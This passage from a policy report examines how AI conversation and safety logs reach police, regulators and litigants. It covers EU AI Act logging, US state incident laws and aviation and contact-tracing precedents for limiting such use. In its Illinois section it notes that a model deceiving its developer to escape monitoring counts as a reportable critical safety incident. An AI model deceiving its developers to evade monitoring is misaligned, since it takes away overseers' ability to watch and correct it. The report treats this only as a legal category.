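| In-depth investigation | 642 | About 80 | 89% |

Staff now miss 150 plotters whom the classifier had caught. Similarly, at Tumbler Ridge, the classifier flagged an account that staff decided not to report. Reviewers also have to open the conversations of about 800,000 innocent users. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the stages make independent mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flags a dark joke, the reviewer may make the same mistake unless they have other information, such as earlier conversations.

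In the same model, if the referral threshold were lowered so that each human stage kept 95% of plotters and 5% of innocent users, the company would report 715 plotters and about 2,000 innocent people. That is 73 more plotters and about 1,900 more innocent people than under the higher threshold. Whether that is worthwhile depends heavily on how the police respond, since a quiet inquiry does far less harm than an armed raid. Futurism pointed out that a malicious person might try to provoke such a raid by typing threats in someone else's name.

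Error rates for AI companies' reports to the police about violence are not public. The nearest figures come from Anthropic, which banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. The bans cover every kind of breach, including use from unsupported countries, and many people never appeal, so the figures don't show how often a report of violence would be wrong. Anthropic could correct those 42,000 mistakes on appeal, but an appeal can't undo a police visit.

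### Warrants for a known user

Police who already have a suspect can also seek a warrant for that person's account without waiting for the company to report anything. The FBI obtained a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, this way, according to *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that the judge did not rule on the defendant's argument that the search would capture privileged material from his defence.

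Investigators can get a warrant even when the crime endangers no one, so a conversation that a company kept to prevent violence can become evidence in a fraud case.

Pfefferkorn thinks the Stored Communications Act clearly protects both prompts and replies as content. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data that pass between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no human is at the other end. A federal agent cited the Act when applying for the first known ChatGPT warrant, in the child exploitation case of September 2025. Pfefferkorn reads this as a tentative concession that the Act applies, but acknowledges that the agent may have copied a standard form. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses content. xAI's policy is more ambiguous because it lists a subpoena as an example of appropriate legal process.

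### Reverse prompt requests

That first warrant sought the name of the user behind a known prompt. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) considered it properly limited because it covered only the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies, and because the affidavit gave ample reason to connect that user with the crime.

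A company that can identify an account from its prompts can probably list every account that entered a given prompt. Pfefferkorn calls a demand for such a list a "reverse prompt warrant". A request for everyone who asked ChatGPT about a protest or an abortion would expose people who may have done nothing illegal. OpenAI's policy requires requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", but it is unclear how the company would apply this to a prompt that many people typed.

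Google's experience suggests that police demands for user data can multiply quickly. Once it began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

An AI company would find that solution harder to copy, because its misuse monitoring has to compare prompts across accounts, and the same search would find the users sought under a reverse prompt warrant. The company could limit this risk by comparing prompts over a short period and then deleting the search index.

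### The companies' published figures

The latest figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover the first half of 2026. Anthropic has published figures up to the end of 2025. Non-content requests are for information such as account details, and content requests are for prompts and replies.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
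| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose from 71 to 794 in 18 months but is still tiny compared with the number of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. One request can cover several accounts. For example, the two content requests Anthropic received covered eight accounts.

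These figures cover only government requests, so they leave out reports that a company makes on its own initiative, including the one that led to the Florida stalking case. Federal law requires OpenAI to report child exploitation, and the company publishes a count of those reports, which was 126,597 for the first half of 2026. It publishes no such count for reports about threats of violence, though Bill C-34 would require one.

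## Logging duties in AI laws and proposals to limit use of the logs

Most of the AI logs described so far exist because companies chose to keep them. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, makes some logs compulsory. American states have instead required companies to report serious incidents. Lawmakers in both places have written detailed rules on what companies must record or disclose, but far fewer on how anyone may use the information afterwards.

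### What the EU AI Act requires companies to record

The logging duty covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or recognises faces at a distance. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
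- helping the provider, the company that develops the system, to monitor it after putting it on the market;
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

Logs kept for model oversight can still reveal a lot about people. For remote biometric identification, a log must contain the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the staff who checked the result. If police ran such a system at a railway station, the log would hold images of the people the system had matched.

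Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Deployers have the same duty under paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, especially data protection law, can override both. The AI Act sets no maximum retention period, so the upper limit for personal data comes from the GDPR.

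In July 2026, the European Union postponed these duties, weeks before most of them were due to take effect. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 have applied since August 2, 2025, under *Article 113* of the original EU AI Act.

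An ordinary chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 12 does not cover the misuse logs that OpenAI and Anthropic keep. However, the July amendment makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as with ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office can order such a provider to retain all the data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act. Such an order could resemble the one that made OpenAI keep deleted chats for the *New York Times* lawsuit, but the AI Office would not need a judge's approval first.

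### Other uses of the logs in Europe

| Who wants the logs | How they get them | Limit on other uses |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's product team | The provider already has them | The GDPR's compatibility test, for personal data |
| A national authority enforcing the AI Act | A reasoned request | It may request only strictly necessary data and must delete them when it no longer needs them |
| The AI Office | A request, decision or inspection | It may use them only for the purpose of the AI Act |
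| An equality body or similar authority | Through the national AI authority | It must need them for its own mandate |
| Police | Criminal procedure | The AI Act leaves this to other laws |

The AI Act does not itself prohibit providers from reusing their logs for product development or sales. Purpose limitation would not apply to a log with no personal data, such as a record of a machine's faults.

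Article 21 of the EU AI Act gives the authorities that enforce the Act access to logs. An immigration office that wanted a hiring system's logs would need a different legal power. Article 78 requires the enforcing authorities to delete the data once they no longer need it "for the purpose for which it was obtained", but does not expressly forbid them to use it for something else before then. The article also lists interests that confidentiality should protect in particular, including trade secrets, national security and criminal proceedings. The list omits the privacy of the people in the logs, although data protection law still applies.

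The Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticise Article 78 from the opposite direction, arguing that its "strictly necessary" standard is undefined, sets too high a bar for regulators and favours company secrecy. That complaint is reasonable for a company's source code or test results, but a high bar is useful for logs of what people typed.

The July amendment has a clearer rule, which lets the AI Office use the information it collects under its new powers "only for the purpose of this Regulation". This is the closest the AI Act comes to a ban on repurposing, but the Act's purpose is broad, since it includes protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The rule also covers only information that the AI Office has collected. If the AI Office orders a company to retain a year of chats, police or litigants can still demand them from the company.

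Article 78 does not affect duties to provide information under national criminal law, so police with the right order can obtain a log that exists only because the AI Act required it. The amendment also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request any information created or maintained under the Act, if they need it for their work. This reuse may well help the people recorded in the logs, for example when an equality body investigates a hiring system that rejects too many women.

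The same amendment is much stricter about sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity. A provider that uses this data to test a high-risk system for bias must apply technical limits on reuse, give no other party access and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Legislators could not have applied all these conditions to logs, since deployers and authorities need to see the logs, but they could have required the technical limits on reuse.

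### Pressure to record more

Data minimisation, the principle that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need, conflicts with the wish for logs that can serve as evidence. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that an ordinary action log often cannot establish whether an AI system broke a rule.

Suppose a bank runs two AI agents. One is allowed to read confidential files about a planned merger, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A log shows that the first agent read a file and the second later sent a message. The bank has a problem only if information from the file reached the message, and the log does not record whether it did.

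Janssen concludes that a log can support such a finding only if it also contains a label that places the event in a legal category, such as "confidential deal information", and a record of how events are related, such as where the content of the message came from. Both are also needed to determine whether protected data left a company, whether a human had the authority and time to intervene, and whether an agent's permission was still valid when it acted.

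The logic is sound but close to true by definition, because nobody can work out an answer from a log that lacks the facts the answer depends on. It is still unclear how often real logs lack those facts. Janssen plans to give three expert panels the same cases, the first with a bare log, the second with a log that includes relations, and the third with a log that includes relations and labels, but has reported no results. If the first panel did as well as the third, the extra records would be unnecessary. Janssen also accepts that the AI Act does not require any particular format. The argument rests more on the Act's requirement for effective human oversight than on Article 12.

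Compliance advice also encourages record-keeping. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that organisations need a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally, because an organisational chart does not prove human oversight.

Labels make a log easier to misuse. If every session that involves health data is labeled, an insurer or police force that obtains the log can find those sessions with one search. But a label can also replace the text. From an entry recording that an agent sent health data to an outside address without approval, an auditor could learn the main thing they need to know without seeing anybody's illness. The auditor could not check whether the label was right, and classifier scores kept after the chats are deleted have the same problem. One compromise would be to delete the text of routine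 sessions early and keep it longer only for sessions under investigation.

Some calls for more information don't require individual records. For example, Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies how much people use AI for purposes such as therapy or screening job applicants, and a company could answer with totals.

### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and report incidents, and protects employees who expose wrongdoing, according to Center Forward (2026). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the state chose disclosure over restrictions on what models can do. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures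 Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar, except that Illinois also requires outside audits.

Little in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, concerns individual users. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through a single incident, for example with a biological weapon. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophe of this kind and, under certain conditions, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but would not normally include a user's plan to kill one person.

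The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. If a developer discovers that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, possibly the police, within 24 hours. The Act does not specify what the developer should hand over in that case, so it decides whether to attach conversations.

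The Illinois rules on audits and incident reports do not require developers to log how people use a model. From 2028, however, auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, which could include safety logs. The developer may, but need not, require auditors to work on its premises and forbid copying. It may impose these limits only to protect trade secrets, security and public safety.

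State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Like Europe's Article 78, this list omits users' privacy. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the section on reporting does not limit how a receiving agency may use them.

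New York's final law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and lets a new office in the state's financial regulator make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says developers will send their safety reports to this office. The original bill would have let the attorney general read developers' unredacted safety protocols. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, lists the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines as in Illinois and says the reports are confidential. A developer that follows an equivalent federal standard must still send the state copies of its incident reports, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

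Confidentiality and purpose limitation are different protections, so a safety office can still send a confidential report to a tax or immigration agency if the law allows the transfer. The three laws are similar, so California's and New York's probably leave much the same gap as Illinois's.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals, none of which is law. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each give a new regulator in the Commerce Department a role in evaluating advanced models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Because these evaluators could see far more than a short incident report contains, Congress would have even more reason to restrict what they may pass to other agencies.

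### A proposal for narrow monitoring

In March 2025 the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, published the most complete set of limits proposed so far. De Mello Barreto suggests that a law on monitoring AI users could:

- make companies scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure;
- forbid the bulk transfer of conversations that the scan did not flag;
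- require deletion after a fixed period unless a warrant preserves the data;
- bar police from using the data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm, even if they discover another crime;
- have independent boards check for gradual expansion;
- let users sue if someone improperly obtains or shares their data.

De Mello Barreto presents these as possible safeguards and concedes that such extensive ones may prove unnecessary. The fourth is the most important because it would restrict police who had obtained a log lawfully, but it is also the hardest to defend in some cases. If a reviewer looking for weapons requests came across a man's plan to murder his former girlfriend, the safeguard, read literally, would stop the police from acting on it. An exception for imminent threats to life would solve this with little loss of protection, provided it was not extended to ordinary crimes.

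Users rarely learn who has read their conversations, so the right to sue would need to be paired with a duty to notify them. The ban on other uses is aimed at law enforcement, so limiting use by a company's advertising team or an opponent in a civil lawsuit would require separate rules.

### The Bank Secrecy Act

The model for this proposal is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress passed to help detect money laundering. Banks had to keep records of their customers' identities and transactions, and report transactions above set amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). According to de Mello Barreto, three features helped it survive:

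- The government needed legal process to obtain the records that banks kept.
- The duties covered specific categories of transaction.
- The records had a clear connection to law enforcement.

An AI law could copy all three limits, but bank reporting did not stay within them. Two years after *Shultz*, the *Miller* ruling left bank records without Fourth Amendment protection. In 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to require reports of suspicious transactions, which banks send without waiting for a subpoena and may not reveal to the customer. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 added intelligence work against international terrorism to the Bank Secrecy Act's stated purposes, which had been criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. The Treasury also left the threshold for reporting cash transactions at $10,000 for decades, so inflation extended reporting to transactions of lower real value.

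Justice Lewis Powell, who voted with the majority in *Shultz*, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, but Congress extended the rules anyway. A duty to report requests for nerve agents could similarly grow into a duty to report any conversation that seems suspicious.

### Limits that a later legislature can lift

The most serious objection to the proposal is that a later Congress could keep the monitoring system and remove its strict limits, because one Congress cannot bind the next. By then the scanners, reporting channels and trained staff would already exist, so expanding the monitoring would cost little. The history of the Bank Secrecy Act supports this objection.

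Scheduled deletion gives some protection because deleted conversations cannot be recovered under a new law. If a company flags 1,000 conversations a day, a change in the law would expose about 90,000 old conversations if the company deletes them after 90 days, and about 730,000 if it keeps them for two years. But deletion does not protect conversations that take place after the change, and the new law could also lengthen the retention period.

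The Constitution is harder to amend than a statute. De Mello Barreto suggested in 2025 that courts might demand stronger safeguards for AI conversations than for bank records, because conversations can reveal intimate thoughts. The main weakness in this argument was that people choose to type their questions, but *Chatrie* has since reduced that weakness. A court might still accept a narrow scan for weapons requests and reject a later, broader one, but users would have to sue and win.

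Lawmakers can at least make any expansion in the use of logs visible by listing the dangers and permitted uses in the statute. If a regulator or minister can add to the list, the logs' purpose can change without a vote.

### Incentives not to look

A duty to report what a company finds may also discourage it from looking. Federal law, for example, requires companies to report the child sexual abuse material they find but does not require them to search for it. Courts have upheld the law partly for that reason. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". A company that searches on the government's orders may count as the government's agent and come under the Fourth Amendment.

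If Congress requires companies only to report the dangers they find, a company can avoid reporting by not searching. Requiring searches, as the Institute for Law and AI proposal seems to, would open the scans to constitutional challenge. The list of dangers would then have to be narrow enough for a court to find the search reasonable, as well as to reassure users.

The strength of the incentive depends on the company. OpenAI's many reports of child exploitation show that the reporting duty has not stopped it from looking. But de Mello Barreto notes that Meta reports abuse material found on public Facebook feeds and cannot detect it in WhatsApp's encrypted messages. AI companies could similarly move their models onto users' own devices, where no central log would record their use. Encryption and local models also protect users from thieves and curious employees, so such a move would not prove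 that a company was avoiding its duties.

The Illinois law has the same weakness, because its 72-hour deadline starts only when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. But it also requires the largest developers to publish how they identify incidents, follow those published procedures and, from 2028, pay for an annual audit of their compliance. An auditor could find that a company had switched off a detection system described in its own plan, without the state ordering a search of anyone's conversations. Developers would have still less reason to avoid looking for incidents if opponents could not use the findings against them in court. Aviation law gives some safety records this protection.

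## Safety records protected by statute, from cockpit recorders to contact tracing

People hide information that others may use against them, and aviation regulators have worked on this problem for half a century. American law restricts how courts, regulators and the public can use several kinds of flight safety records. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments hurriedly wrote similar restrictions for apps that recorded whom people had met. Some of these protections held, but others failed within months.

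### Cockpit voice recordings

An airliner's cockpit voice recorder captures the crew's conversation and the sounds around them. After an accident, the recording goes to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

Section 1114 of title 49 of the U.S. Code forbids the NTSB from publishing cockpit audio. The NTSB must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its factual reports on the accident. An employee who releases a recording without permission faces disciplinary action, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019).

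Section 1154 of the U.S. Code covers lawsuits. A party cannot obtain the recording through discovery unless a judge first listens to it in private and decides that:

- the available transcript does not give the party enough information for a fair trial;
- the recording is necessary to fill the gap.

The judge must then issue a protective order that limits the recording to that case and to people who need it. If the recording becomes evidence, the court must seal it. The statute also bars any use of the NTSB's accident reports in damages suits. These rules set a much higher bar than the ordinary test of relevance and proportionality, under which OpenAI had to produce ChatGPT conversations.

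A judge found that the standard for disclosure had been met in litigation over Continental Connection Flight 3407, which crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, killing 50 people. The victims' families wanted the cockpit audio, as did the aircraft's manufacturer, Bombardier, which blamed the pilots. The airline, Colgan Air, objected that disclosure would invade the crew's privacy and sensationalize the claims of pilot error.

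*Court Orders Production of Audio Recording of Cockpit Voice Recorder* (Nemsick, 2010) describes how the judge listened to the cockpit recording and ordered Colgan to produce it. The transcript had minor errors and some entries out of order. The families' experts were entitled to question the NTSB committee's decisions to mark words as "unintelligible" or "non-pertinent". Tone of voice, volume and background noise might also reveal the pilots' state of mind. The NTSB had finished its investigation, so disclosure could no longer disrupt it.

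Most of these reasons would apply to almost any crash, because no transcript conveys tone of voice and an expert can always dispute a label. Nemsick cites two earlier cases in which judges ordered disclosure on similar grounds. In practice, the statute keeps recordings from the public much better than from litigants.

### The international standard

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Under standard 5.12, states should not release cockpit recordings, witness statements and similar records for purposes other than accident investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. Each country writes its own version of this balancing test.

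Canada's statutory protection for cockpit recordings came before its Supreme Court after an Air Canada flight hit the ground while landing in snow at Halifax in March 2015, sending 25 people to hospital. Passengers sued, and the manufacturer, Airbus, asked for the recording because the pilots could not remember important details, such as whether they had discussed using another runway. In *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll‑Byrne* (2022), seven of the nine judges upheld an order to disclose it.

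The majority stressed that secrecy is the default. A party seeking a recording must show that it contains evidence that matters to the case and is unavailable elsewhere. A judge may cut out irrelevant conversation, limit who hears the rest and, as in this case, require the recipients to destroy the recording when the lawsuit ends. Canadian law also forbids any use of the recordings to discipline pilots. The two dissenting judges would have sent the case back because they thought the judge who ordered disclosure had made several legal errors.

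### Why pilots accept being recorded

The law requires airline pilots to fly with a cockpit voice recorder, but their unions have bargained over its limits. The device records over its oldest audio, so it never holds a history of a pilot's working life. For decades it kept the last 30 minutes, and later the last two hours. When American regulators and investigators wanted recorders that keep 25 hours, the largest pilots' union opposed the change unless Congress strengthened protections against public release. Congress required the longer recordings in 2024 and, in the same law, barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and airlines from using them to punish crew members.

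Consent matters more for records that airlines make voluntarily. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance, an airline collects digital data from routine flights, such as how fast its aircraft descend before landing, to look for dangerous trends. Airlines and pilots' associations told the FAA they would stop taking part unless it wrote a limit on enforcement into its regulations.

The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) added section 13.401 to the agency's regulations. Under that section, if the FAA has approved an airline's programme, it will not use the programme's data in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, "except for criminal or deliberate acts". The draft rule would have banned only punitive enforcement and let the FAA use the data to compel corrections. The FAA dropped that power after most commenters objected.

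In return, the airline must correct the hazards it finds, tell the FAA what it has done and send the agency statistics drawn from many flights. The airline keeps the records of individual flights. If it ignores a hazard, the FAA can withdraw its approval, which ends the protection for data collected afterwards.

The protection covers the data but not the facts behind them. The FAA said it would use the statistics to decide where to send inspectors, and it can punish any violation the inspectors see for themselves. A similar rule for AI logs would let a regulator learn from a company's statistics that a safeguard was failing, test the product, and act on the result without reading anyone's conversations.

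### Reports sent to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident, but United had warned only its pilots. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), the crash led to the first American reporting system.

The FAA started the system in 1975 and within months handed the reports to NASA, because pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), each report has a strip with the sender's name. NASA stamps the strip and returns it as proof of filing, normally without keeping a copy, and removes other identifying details from the report. The FAA says confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

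A pilot who has broken a rule can use the stamped strip to avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The pilot must have:

- broken the rule by accident;
- not committed a crime, caused an accident or shown a lack of competence;
- had no violation established against them in the previous five years;
- sent the report within ten days.

The rule also bars the FAA from using information derived from a report, which goes further than the rule on flight data. But NASA forwards reports about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports about accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached in both cases.

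Protection can fail when a second copy exists. Airline employees also report problems through the Aviation Safety Action Program, which their employer runs with the FAA. After a Comair crash in Kentucky killed 49 people in August 2006, the victims' lawyers asked Comair for its reports. Comair argued that they were privileged, and the FAA, Southwest Airlines and a pilots' union supported it (Claims Journal, 2008).

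The judge ruled that Comair's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) reports were not privileged, because the regulations restricted disclosure by the FAA but gave the airline no privilege in court, according to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008). Comair handed over the reports, AIN (2008) reported. In 2012 Congress strengthened the protection of such reports in section 44735 of the U.S. Code, but that section restricts what the FAA tells the public and leaves the airline's own copy open to discovery. A law that protected AI incident reports only in a regulator's hands would likewise leave the copies held by the company that wrote them open to discovery.

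### Evidence that protection increases reporting

Denmark provides the clearest before-and-after evidence. In 1997 its aviation authority had to reveal the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom of information law. Christensen, who was an official at the authority, says there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

Denmark's parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001. The new law made reporting compulsory, stopped the aviation authority from disclosing reports, and barred prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. It also made breaking the confidentiality rule an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. Over the next two years, reports about flight operations rose by more than 75%, and air traffic controllers reported many incidents of a kind the authority had not heard about before (Denmark, *Implementation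 of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation*, 2003).

The rise is weak evidence for confidentiality because Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time. The earlier fall is stronger evidence, since disclosure was the main change. But both come from one small country, and the authority had an interest in a stronger law.

Canada's Supreme Court was sceptical of a related argument from accident investigators, that pilots would speak less freely in the cockpit, or even erase recordings, if courts released recordings too often. The investigators pointed to New Zealand, where crews may have disabled their recorders after a court ruling. The Supreme Court accepted that some pilots might hold back but thought the effect was easy to exaggerate, and it refused to accept the risk that pilots would break the law as a reason for secrecy.

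These positions are compatible. Pilots in difficulty have to talk to each other even if a court might later hear the recording, but a pilot who lands safely after a mistake can choose not to report it. Protection therefore probably matters most for records that exist only because someone chose to make them.

### TraceTogether and the promise to Singapore's users

Contact-tracing apps also depended on trust, since most governments wanted people to install them voluntarily. Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. Phones with the app exchanged temporary codes over Bluetooth when they came near each other and stored them for 25 days. If a user tested positive, the health ministry could ask for the codes stored on their phone and match them to the phone numbers of people who had been nearby.

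Singapore's government promised to use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. On January 4, 2021, when nearly 80% of residents were using the TraceTogether app or a wearable token, a junior minister told Parliament that the police could also obtain the data. The Criminal Procedure Code lets police demand any record they need for an investigation, and nobody had exempted TraceTogether. The police had already used this power in one murder case. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the programme, admitted that he had not thought of the Criminal Procedure Code when he made the promise.

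The promise failed because of an old statute with general wording, which is harder to guard against than deliberate deceit. Australia's limits on access to phone metadata had failed in the same way.

Parliament passed a law within a month. It overrides other statutes and limits police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual offences. An official who misuses the data can face a fine of S$20,000, two years in prison or both. The law required the government to stop collecting data and delete what it held once the pandemic no longer justified the system. The government closed TraceTogether in early 2023 and said it had deleted the identifiable data, except for the data in the murder case.

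Although the law gave users less protection than the original promise, courts could enforce it. But by then, people who objected had little choice about using TraceTogether, because the government was making it a condition of entering many public places.

### COVIDSafe and the Australian inspectors

Australia restricted the use of its contact-tracing data by law before collecting any. A ministerial order took effect the day before the COVIDSafe app launched in April 2020, and Parliament replaced it with a statute in May, when more than five million people had registered. Anyone who collected, used or disclosed the data for an unauthorized purpose faced up to five years in prison. It was also a crime to make someone install the app, for example as a condition of employment.

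The statute overrode any other federal law that would have allowed a forbidden use, so police could not rely on an older power to obtain the data. A later Act could allow access only if it did so expressly, and a general law about something else would not be enough.

Australia's privacy commissioner supervised the COVIDSafe contact-tracing scheme, and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who has access to the intelligence agencies' secret files, checked whether the agencies had obtained data from the app. The Inspector-General reported that in the six months to November 2020, agencies had collected some COVIDSafe data incidentally while lawfully gathering other data. The statute allowed this if they deleted the COVIDSafe data as soon as practicable and did not look at it. The Inspector-General found no evidence that any agency had decrypted, accessed or used the data, and planned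 further inspections to confirm that it had been deleted.

An agency that intercepts internet traffic in bulk will almost inevitably collect some protected data, so a ban on collection alone would have been unrealistic. The ban on use and the duty to delete were more workable, but only an inspector with access to secret systems could check that the agency complied.

COVIDSafe did little to test the law because the app worked too poorly for police to gain much from its data. It had found 17 contacts whom human tracers had missed by the time the government shut it down in August 2022. Police had more reason to want data from the apps that states used to record visits to shops and restaurants, which the federal statute did not cover. In Western Australia, police obtained check-in data in two investigations, one into the murder of a former motorcycle gang leader. The state banned the practice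 in June 2021.

### How police used Luca in Germany

Luca, a private German app that recorded visits to restaurants and events, had stronger technical protection than TraceTogether. The company encrypted visitors' stored details, and reading them required keys from both the venue and the local health office. A federal law in force since November 2020 also barred the authorities from using such contact data for anything except tracing infections.

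In November 2021 a man fell after leaving a restaurant in Mainz and later died. Police looking for witnesses asked the health office to create a fictitious infection case in the contact-tracing system, and it did. The restaurant then released its guests' data, and police contacted 21 people. After journalists reported this in January 2022, prosecutors admitted that there had been no sufficient legal basis and apologised. The state's data protection commissioner opened an investigation.

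The encryption worked as designed, and both key holders, the health office and the restaurant, used their keys. Requiring two keys protects against one dishonest holder, but the restaurant could not tell whether the reported infection was real. The system would have been harder to abuse if the health office had needed to attach a verified test result. Under German law, regulators also generally cannot fine public authorities, so the health office and police had less to fear than a company would.

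### Apple and Google's system without a contact list

Apple and Google released a different system in May 2020, and many countries built their apps on it, including Germany's official one. It worked in four steps:

1. Each phone generated a new random key every day and used it to make codes that changed about every 15 minutes.
2. Phones broadcast their codes over Bluetooth and stored the codes they received for 14 days.
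3. A user who tested positive could choose to upload their own recent daily keys to a server.
4. Every other phone downloaded those keys, worked out the codes they would have produced and checked for a match in its own memory.

The contact-tracing server held random keys from infected users and no record of whom they had met. Police with a valid warrant could not obtain a national list of contacts, because none existed. They could still seize a phone, and in 2021 researchers found that Android phones had been writing the contact-tracing codes to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read.

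| System | Where contact data went | Limit on other uses | Known use or collection for another purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | Health ministry, after a positive test | A promise, then a statute from February 2021 | Police, in one murder case |
| COVIDSafe | Central store, after a positive test | Criminal law that overrode other statutes | Incidental collection by intelligence agencies |
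| Luca | Encrypted central store of visits | Statutory ban and two keys | Police, to find witnesses |
| Apple–Google | Users' phones only | No central list to demand | None from a central list |

Because of this protection, health authorities could not telephone the people an infected user had met, check whether those people had isolated, or trace several cases back to one party or workplace. The phone's owner alone decided whether to act on a warning. Authorities also found it harder to judge whether the system worked.

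The app for England and Wales had no central store of contacts, but it still sent the health service anonymous daily counts. Epidemiologists at Oxford and their colleagues used those counts to estimate that the app had prevented roughly 280,000 to 590,000 infections by the end of 2020. COVIDSafe achieved almost nothing despite its central store, partly because it ran poorly on iPhones.

### Features that could carry over to AI logs

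A ban that overrides other statutes made the greatest legal difference. A law on AI safety logs would have to list the kinds of access it blocks, including police powers, regulators' requests and civil discovery, and cover the company's copy as well as the government's. A requirement like Australia's, that any later exception be express, would not stop a future legislature from allowing access to the logs, but it would make lawmakers vote on it openly.

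Penalties should apply to officials as well as companies, since public authorities broke the rule in Mainz. Enforcing them also requires an investigator outside the police, or a breach will come to light only if a journalist hears of it.

Singapore and Australia were eventually able to close their contact-tracing systems because pandemics end. Attempts to misuse AI will not end in the same way, so a sunset clause could force lawmakers to review the monitoring powers but would probably not end the monitoring. A fixed deletion date for each record is a better substitute. Cockpit voice recorders have long limited retention in a similar way, by recording over old audio on a short loop.

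Australia's Inspector-General could inspect agencies that courts and journalists had no access to. An inspector of AI logs would similarly need access to the company and to any police or intelligence agency that received its data.

Keeping no central store of logs protects them if the law is changed or broken, but misuse monitoring can rarely do without one. Some model oversight can use totals instead, like the flight statistics that airlines send to the FAA.

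### Where the comparison breaks down

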